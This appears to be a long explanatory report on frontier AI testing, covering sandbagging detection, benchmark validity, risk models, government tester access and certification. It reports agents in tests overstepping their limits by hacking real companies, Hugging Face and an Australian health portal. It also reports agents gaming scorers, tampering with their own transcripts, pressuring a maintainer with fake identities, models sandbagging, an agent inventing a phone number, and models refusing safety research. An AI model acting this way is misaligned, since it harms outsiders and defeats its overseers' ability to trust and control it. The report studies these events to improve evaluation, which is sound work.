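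In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI tested ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. A red team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions. A blue team could not reliably identify which models were holding back. Methods that used only the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones too well. Methods that examined the models' internal activity were more promising, but they did not solve the problem.

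Recovering the hidden ability was easier than identifying the sandbagging models. Changing the prompt did not reliably recover it, but training the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration of the task restored their full performance. The honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

A tester who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, and can report the score after training. Training the model requires permission, equipment and a correct demonstration, which may not exist for a task that no human has solved. The experiment used models that people had trained to sandbag, and a model that learned to sandbag in some other way might respond differently to the same training.

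Refusals create a similar ambiguity. Nexairi Mentis reports that some models in UK AISI's case study frequently refused to help with safety research. The study tested for sabotage, in which a model secretly does bad work. A refusal also leaves the work undone, but the researcher knows about it and can ask another model.

### Tests that reached outsiders

A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can be more dangerous than one that correctly recognises a test. It may attack a real company's computers because it thinks they are part of the exercise.

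Several test set-ups in 2026 made this mistake easy. Irregular accidentally gave OpenAI models internet access during an exercise about a fictional company, and the models broke into the website of a real company with the same name, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a research model that, unable to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and got into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the account it had reached had "no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge". It is encouraging that the model stopped, but it had already compromised a real company.

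**Hugging Face.** The largest of these incidents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

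Many of the agents had tasks that the benchmark's developers had unintentionally made impossible. They worked together on a general way to fool the scoring software, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. The agents already had answers that would have passed, but did not submit them because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway.

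Some agents sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Most statistics used in agent testing assume that runs are independent, and this behaviour undermines that assumption. When agents share what they learn, a thousand runs can amount to one large attempt. Containment therefore has to separate agents from one another as well as from the outside world.

The agents also interfered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, parts of the record did not match what the agent had done. METR saw only small attempts at this but could not rule out more extensive tampering, which would be harder to notice. Scanners and human reviewers are useful only if the transcript is accurate, so testers need a record that the agent cannot alter.

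METR's account also has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of the company's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page report the same day, and METR did not check that report's claims.

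**UK AISI.** AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the institute's own incident, which also happened in July. The testers had deliberately given agents internet access to download tools, so the incident did not involve an escape. They had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. They ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

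Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used.

Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, so nobody knows whether a clearer sign that the people were real would have stopped them.

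AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks on software projects, this time in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

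**The Australian health portal.** Containment can also fail in a test unrelated to hacking. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public healthcare spending in Australia for an internal evaluation. Whiteman, Gold and Saltman report in *'Extreme concern' over first known AI hack of a government system* that the agent got past restrictions on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

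A laboratory that applies strict controls only to cyber tests would not have contained this agent. The research group Transluce found that agents had tried to get into other websites, including a university library's, since at least March, but none had succeeded.

Researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack warn that stronger controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But controls and monitoring can limit how long an incident lasts. AISI noticed its agents' behaviour three days after it began and stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI learned of the Australian breach only in August, during a wider review of its models' activity, and notified the government on 10 September through a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)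 reports that the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

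## What does a test result say about real use?

Even if a model neither cheats nor recognises the test, people can draw the wrong conclusion from its score. Suppose a model finds the flaw in 83 of 100 short programs, and someone concludes that it will help criminals harm hospital patients. That conclusion depends on five claims, and each can be false even if the ones before it are true.

| Claim | How it could be false |
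|---|---|
| The model would find the flaw in about 83% of similar programs. | Its developer may have trained it on these 100. |
| It is good at finding flaws in software. | It may spot textbook mistakes in 30 lines of code but get lost in a million. |
| A coding assistant built on it is good at finding flaws. | The assistant's filters may block the request. |
| A criminal with the assistant could break into a hospital's network. | The hospital may have fixed the flaw, or its staff may notice the intruder. |
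| Patients would come to harm. | Staff may be able to work from paper records until the network is back. |

The score can also understate the danger. An assistant that can run programs may find flaws that the model alone would miss, and a hospital may have older, weaker software than anything in the test.

Statistics help mainly with the first claim. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by Canada's AI safety institute, gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100. Adding thousands of short programs to the test would narrow this range but provide no more evidence about hospitals.

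The second claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The third and fourth depend on external validity, or whether the result holds outside the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity. The Network also asks testers to record whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts a real-world outcome.

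### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They found these by filtering 46,114 papers from six leading conferences with keywords, a language model and human checks. A team of 29 experts then answered the same 21 questions about each benchmark.

Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two benchmarks designed to measure it could rank the same models differently. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

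Many benchmarks also reuse questions from human exams or older benchmarks, which can distort what they measure. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. An AIME score therefore would not have predicted how models of the time handled larger numbers, which they had trouble with.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark from the institutes' first joint test, generally valid for school mathematics. But models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original questions were in their training data. The researchers also call for more care in treating a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning, since the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic.

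Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. This is less serious than it sounds, because few benchmarks could do well on every question, and a benchmark may measure the right thing even if its paper includes no justification for it. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it is weak evidence about the tests that institutes build for themselves.

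*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how to check validity from the scores themselves. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). Their scores should also be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest way to express this is a latent factor model, which treats each score as the product of a hidden ability and some error:

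score on benchmark j = λⱼ × ability + errorⱼ

Here the loading λⱼ is how strongly benchmark j reflects the ability. If scores and ability are on a standard scale and the errors are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Two mathematics tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72. But if the first test also had a correlation of 0.70 with a history test, the two mathematics tests could be correlated mostly because both reflect general ability. This is a problem with language models because the stronger ones tend to do better at almost everything.

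Even a set of benchmarks that passes both checks may not predict real performance. For example, ten tests made of short programs could give perfectly consistent results and still all poorly predict how a model handles large programs.

### Why a good model can make a bad product

A model that does well on medical exam questions may still be a poor basis for software that writes up doctors' appointments. The software adds instructions, patient records, filters and memory, and each can introduce or catch errors. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore separates model safety evaluations, which examine the outputs of a model alone, from contextual evaluations.

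Singapore AISI recommends testing the software in a copy of its real working conditions, with the same access, filters and tools that the doctors would have, and with the product's stored history. Software that remembers earlier sessions might copy one patient's allergy into another's notes, and a tester who always starts with an empty memory would miss this. Any stand-in for a connected service, such as the records database, has to behave like the real one.

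The test data should also come from the real task, so for this product testers need appointment summaries rather than multiple-choice questions. They can first list the topics, types of failure and levels of difficulty, and then choose cases from each category. Real records are private, so testers often have to generate artificial ones. Singapore AISI considers it essential to check the artificial records with experts and against real user logs. Otherwise the invented patients may describe their symptoms much more clearly than real patients.

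As with the airline agent, testers need to score the steps as well as the outcome, for example whether the software looked up a dose or guessed it. Testers can check the exact sequence of steps if the software follows a fixed workflow. If an agent chooses its own steps, they need looser milestones, such as whether it updated the right file. Testers should also compare what an agent did with what it claims to have done.

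There is no universal pass mark for products as different as these. Singapore AISI suggests deciding which failures are unacceptable regardless of the average score, and judging the rest against an earlier version, a similar product or human performance. The hospital might insist on fixing any error that puts one patient's drugs in another's notes, but accept clumsy sentences if doctors' own notes contain just as many.

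NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers organisations a general method for designing tests around their own needs. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) NIST released this draft, numbered AI 200-2, in August and took comments until 6 October. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages. An organisation states its objectives ("articulate and organize"), decides what to measure and how ("define and construct"), runs the tests ("apply and measure"), and works out what the results mean for its decision ("synthesize and interrogate").

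In NIST's terms, Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The hospital might define a Block for dosing errors and collect data on it from an Event in which doctors use the software with actors playing patients.

The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes this because organisations tend to turn such lists into box-ticking. NIST also warns of Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being useful once people make it their target. But without a standard list, a seller could choose objectives that its product already meets, so buyers should ask what the test left out, which is one of the questions Marks recommends.

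Results from tailored tests are also hard to compare. Two hospitals may have different records and patients, so a good result at one is limited evidence about the other, even for the same software. Singapore AISI lists comparability among the unsolved problems. It also recommends monitoring products after launch, because their behaviour can change when their users or connected services change.

### Testing in the open world

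Some researchers give an agent a long task in the real world instead of in a replica. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Typically, the task would take a person days or weeks, people may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and the researchers study the agent's logs closely instead of averaging many scores.

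They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Tasks precise enough for software to grade are also precise enough for developers to train on, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. An agent can also look weaker than it is, for example when it fails because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. Cost also limits what benchmarks can test. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents write one compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), which would be too expensive to repeat for hundreds of tasks.

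For their own test, the researchers asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, post a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which couldn't find login details the team had given it. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

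The logs showed that the agent gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. It also cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour without being asked. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, so Apple's approval is not strong evidence of quality.

One success shows that the task is possible, but not how often the agent would manage it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests cannot cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. No one can repeat the test exactly, since Apple may change its process and later agents may find accounts of the experiment online. The team published its logs, so others can check the analysis but not reproduce the run. Human help also makes the result harder to interpret. The team treated a crash of the agent's scaffold as an infrastructure fault, but says this was a judgement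 call.

One success was still enough reason to warn Apple. The researchers told its security team four weeks before publishing, because agents might soon flood the App Store with apps. A business that wants to rely on such an agent would need to see many more test runs.

Open-world tests also involve people who never agreed to take part. In AI Village, a project in which groups of agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend monitoring agents automatically during the run, perhaps with a second agent.

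### From an ability to a harm

An agent that can publish an app does not necessarily harm anyone. To get from an ability to a harm, testers need a risk model. A very simple one for the hospital attacks would be

expected harm = number of attackers × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

Suppose an uplift study finds that the coding assistant raises each attacker's chance of success from 2% to 4%. That means one more successful attack a year if 50 people try, and 100 more if 5,000 try. The study can't show how many people will try, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the police.

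The Network has not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model. According to UK AISI, the main argument for requiring one is that risk models tie tests to concrete scenarios instead of abstract abilities. They can also show that testers are measuring the wrong thing. For example, if most attackers already find flaws easily but get caught later, an AI that scores higher at finding flaws adds little danger, and testers should look at whether AI helps attackers avoid detection.

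The EU already requires companies that sign its Code of Practice to do risk modelling. In *A call for better risk modelling*, Jan and Charbel support this requirement but consider the current methods severely flawed. They want risk models to produce explicit estimates, such as the expected number of deaths from releasing a model. They argue that such estimates communicate danger more clearly than vague warnings and could help reconcile experts who disagree.

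A risk model can make an estimate of harm look more precise than it is. If the number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of 100, so is the expected harm, however good the test. A risk model also leaves out any route to harm that the people who built it didn't think of. Still, anyone who makes a claim about harm relies on some risk model, and it is better to write the assumptions down. A tester who reports only that model A finds more flaws than model B doesn't need one. ISED refers readers to a post by the EU AI Office's Safety Unit, in the same series as the Singaporean and Canadian papers, on specifying which risks or opportunities a test covers.

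Testers also decide which harms to look for. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other American groups object that NIST's draft on benchmarks, AI 800-2, gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. The alliance tried the draft on language models that recommended homes, checking for racial steering (directing buyers of different races to different areas). It found that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure.

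A model could earn a high average score by giving every buyer a suitable home, while sending Black and white buyers with the same budget to different neighbourhoods. The groups want NIST to recommend tests for unequal treatment and unequal outcomes, and to support benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and employment. They also want human checks, because people who read the alliance's raw data found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

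The letter doesn't say how often the models steered buyers, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Its criticism of the guidance is still sound, because even a careful procedure cannot detect a harm that nobody chose to measure.

### The evaluation gap

The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations back it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, quotes the 2025 edition as already warning that an evaluation gap for safety "persists".

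*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes the following:

- balance standard tests with ones adapted to particular languages, cultures and uses
- test systems throughout their lives, not only in controlled conditions
- build up a supply of qualified examiners and better ways to explain results
- fit the tests to each organisation's role, such as developing a model or deploying it
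- involve governments, companies, academics and civil society in designing evaluations

These steps are reasonable, but they mostly concern how to organise evaluation, and following them all would not show that any particular score predicts anything. To find out, researchers would have to record scores before release, follow the products in use, and see whether those with better scores caused fewer problems. The second step could provide the data if testers kept the early results and compared them with the later ones.

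### When is a clean result reassuring?

If a model fails every task in a test for a dangerous ability, that may be only weak evidence that it isn't dangerous. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds on ability, because people may get more out of a model in real use than testers did. The result is more reassuring if the test was likely to reveal the ability in a model that had it.

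Say that experts put the chance that the model has the ability at 20% before the test. If the test would detect the ability in only 30% of the models that have it, and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

or 15%. If the test would detect it in 95% of such models, the chance falls to about 1%. Both tests would produce the same sentence in a report, that the testers found no dangerous ability.

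To justify the stronger conclusion, testers therefore need evidence about the test as well as the model. They can run the test on models known to have the ability, including some trained to hide it, and count how many it detects. They also have to search at least as skilfully as the attackers they are worried about, and use a risk model that covers the plausible routes to harm. The result is more reassuring if the model fails by a wide margin, such as at the easiest necessary step rather than only at the last.

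The conclusion would still apply only to that model, with similar tools and attackers no more capable than the testers. It would need reassessing whenever someone built a better scaffold.

This kind of argument also works only while models fail the tests. Kapoor and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to show that safeguards or some other obstacle would prevent the harm. This is harder to show because red-teamers have bypassed even well-defended systems.

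## Who gets to test, how early, and with what access?

Failing to find an ability is reassuring only if the testers had a good chance of finding it. That chance depends partly on the developer, who decides when outsiders receive a model and how much of it they can examine. UK AISI and CAISI cannot demand access, so they must negotiate for it.

### What testers need

How long an institute has with a model before release determines which tests it can run. UK AISI's full sequence, from automated tests to red-teaming, can take more than a month. A tester who receives a model three days before launch can run only quick automated tests, and the developer will have almost no time to fix any problems those tests reveal. Testing after launch is still useful, but by then attackers may have the model too. If testing happens very early, the developer may keep training the model afterwards, so the results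 may not apply to the version it releases.

Testers who want to measure ability also need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30 of the other 40. Its success rate without refusals could be anywhere from 30%, if it would have failed every task it refused, to 90%, if it would have solved them all. More runs won't narrow that range if the model keeps refusing. But a model without safeguards is more dangerous to test. UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters in the July tests in which agents attacked outsiders.

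Reading a model's reasoning helps testers find out why it failed. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model didn't know the right one or chose to hide it. OpenAI's o3 once considered hiding the right answer in this way, and testers could see this in its written reasoning. However, models leave a lot out of their written reasoning, so a lack of suspicious remarks is only weak evidence of honesty.

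Testers can look for stronger evidence if they have access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They can then examine its internal activity or train it further. UK AISI used further training to recover the hidden abilities in its sandbagging experiment. The developer can allow this work without handing over a copy of the weights by running the testers' experiments on its own computers, though it may then learn what they are looking for.

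Information about training can change what a score means. Suppose a model finds the flaw in 83 of 100 short programs, and the developer discloses that 50 of those programs were in its training data. If the model got 48 of those 50 right, it got only 35 of the other 50, or 70%. Testers also need to know whether the developer trained the model not to mention tests, because if so, they can infer very little from its silence.

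If testers need a developer's permission to publish, the public record can be misleading even when every report in it is accurate. Suppose testers find serious problems in 10 of 40 models, and the developers let them publish 5 of those 10 reports and 27 of the 30 favourable ones. The public will see problems in 5 of 32 models, or 16%, when the true share is 25%.

In 2025, developers gave the British and American institutes "deep system access" for work on safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to go further and place evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. Such evaluators could look up how a company had trained a model, whereas METR, in its six days at OpenAI,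 had to work within a scope the company set.

### What the US government gets

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which should let evaluators use questions that are too sensitive to send to a company's servers. The announcement does not mention weights, visible reasoning or training data, so it is unclear whether CAISI could repeat UK AISI's experiment on a new model.

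On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a separate process for models with advanced cyber abilities. Several departments develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The process is voluntary, and the order creates no power to license models or block their release.

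The White House originally proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Thirty days is enough for automated tests, a closer look at worrying results and perhaps some red-teaming. It is too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's, which would have fitted into the original 90.

The White House finalised the framework for these reviews in August but still had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from anonymous sources. They told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly (*Scoop*, 2026). Companies store the models in high-security environments during the review and keep detailed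 logs of who uses them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to what people will use, but leaves less time to fix problems.

The framework excludes open models, which seems a serious gap. Developers can't patch or recall downloaded copies, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

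There is a good case for classifying the test questions, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for the test. The reason for keeping the review's rules secret is less clear. Only participating companies were to receive details of the White House framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which left researchers and US allies to guess at them. Organisations on the left and right jointly asked the White House to release the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The group Protect Democracy sued for information and received 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

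### Who tests first?

Axios's sources could not say whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. In September, the uncertainty became a practical problem for the United Kingdom.

In April, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access, the first time it had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before launch.

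ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. That restriction does not fully explain the decision. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI was able to test the earlier Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected US organisations.

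On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that the companies were American and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, which described it as a change of policy. The British government played down the effect on its institute, but argued that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone.

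The American reason has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in software endangers anyone who hasn't fixed them, and each extra tester is another place the model or its findings could leak from. UK AISI's July incident shows that a government laboratory can lose control of an agent. But American testers pose the same risk, and testing a model in a closed laboratory exposes far fewer people than releasing it.

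A second tester can also find flaws the first one missed. If two institutes each found 70% of a model's serious flaws, and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 91%. The real gain would be smaller because both would tend to miss the hardest flaws. The institutes could test at the same time without delaying a launch. If the US institute goes first and takes the full 30 days, the developer has to postpone the release or give the UK institute only the remaining time.

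The Trump administration soon withdrew its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the next day that he was "very confident" UK AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

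Later that month the British government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money can pay for more staff and computing power, but developers can still withhold access to their models.

### Can a tester be independent without a right to test?

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, even if nobody threatens to withdraw access. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that such an institute "has no teeth" and that testing should be mandatory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* also gives the counter-argument that withholding one model might be a single decision rather than a policy. Narayan has defended voluntary testing but has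 not ruled out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

Private evaluators face similar pressure. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes their lopsided relationship with the companies they assess and possible conflicts of interest. They may get more work after the White House accord of 29 September, in which six AI companies volunteered to use outside evaluators, among other measures (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). But if a company can choose its evaluator, it can replace one whose findings it dislikes.

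Government testers also have to be independent of their own governments. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that the White House had asked officials at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

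The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April and the next after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes another problem with Executive Order 14409. The NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If the threshold were too high because the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, a dangerous model would fall below it, and the agency that made the error would confirm that the model was not covered. The director must consult other officials, which may help, but they belong to the same administration.

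The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Its examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

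The federation considers the proposal's cost manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Time may be the harder constraint, since a week spent preparing the assessors would take almost a quarter of the 30-day review. The centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the Defense Department funds them and the NSA is part of it. They could still catch technical errors, especially if they could record disagreements that the NSA could not remove.

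### What should testers publish?

CAISI has released few results lately. The Associated Press reports that in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, had reported that the centre would keep evaluating models but might not be free to share its findings. CAISI still publishes on methods, and on 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring human uplift (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026); "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI). Such guidance helps other testers but doesn't show how any particular model performed.

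The British government is also selective about what it discloses. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 which developers had given UK AISI early access to their latest models, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So if UK AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it had no access, found nothing of interest or found something too sensitive to release.

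Canada's AI safety institute recommends openness by default, except for details that would help someone cause harm or spoil the test. ISED says testers should publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. These conflicts include the tester's relationship with the developer, which should be disclosed so that readers can decide whether they want a second opinion.

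The institute wants testers to withhold dangerous questions and answers, working attack methods, and test questions that could end up in training data. It suggests giving different readers different levels of detail. A tester who finds a jailbreak, for example, could send the full method to the developer, which needs it to fix the weakness. Government institutes in the Network could also receive it through a secure channel. The public could learn what kind of safeguard failed and how long the attack took to develop, but not the prompts.

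For a dangerous set of questions, ISED recommends publishing an account of how experts wrote and checked them, perhaps with harmless invented examples. For questions that are harmless but could contaminate training data, ISED suggests releasing some, keeping the rest private, and comparing a model's scores on the two parts. If a later model scores 90% on the public questions and 70% on equally difficult private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so ISED argues that testers need to withhold a large proportion.

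This approach seems right, but it gives the tester a lot of discretion, and a government could label a finding sensitive because it is embarrassing. Testers could partly address this by publishing a few facts about every test, such as the model's name, the dates, the kind of access and whether anyone had asked them to withhold results. These facts would rarely help an attacker, and they would show where results are missing from the public record.

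### What should testers do first?

No institute has enough staff to run every test on every model. Staff time may limit testing more than computing power does, since attempts on the cyber range Zero Energy took few resources compared with the months that UK AISI's specialists spent building it.

The French institute INESIA advises starting from the decision that a test will inform, which can rule out tests that would otherwise look important. Suppose an institute has six weeks and enough staff for one thorough study. Tests have already shown that model A can help novices with hacking, and its developer has applied its strongest safeguards. Model B is close to the ability level at which its developer would add safeguards. Another ability test on model A would probably change nothing, so the institute would learn more by attacking that model's safeguards. An ability test on model B could determine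 whether its developer adds safeguards before release.

Following the advice too strictly would favour risks that officials already worry about, because those are the ones they have decisions to make about. Nobody would have commissioned a test of whether agents on separate tasks would organise an attack together, as OpenAI's agents did in July. To address this, an institute could reserve some staff time for open-ended exploration.

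Institutes can also save effort by dividing the work. One could build cyber ranges, another could test safeguards in several languages, and they could share the results within the Network. But this works only if developers give each institute access to the model in time, which UK AISI could not count on in September.

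## What would certification add?

Even when institutes share their test results, each reader has to decide whether a result is good enough for their purpose. With certification, an independent body makes that decision by checking the product against written requirements, and it can withdraw the certificate if the product stops meeting them. The procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements is called conformity assessment, and certification is the written statement that the body issues at the end.

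### From a test to a certificate

A smoke alarm goes through every step of this process. Most of the steps have an obvious counterpart for a chatbot.

| Step | Smoke alarm | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | Sound before smoke reaches a stated density | Refuse to help with a stated misuse, up to a stated failure rate |
| Accepted test method | Fill a chamber with a measured amount of smoke | No method that everyone accepts |
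| Competent tester | A laboratory with calibrated instruments | A team whose results others can reproduce |
| Independent decision | A reviewer who did not run the tests | The same |
| Bounded statement | This model of alarm, used indoors | This version, with these filters and tools |
| Surveillance | Buy alarms from shops and test them | Send test requests to the live product |
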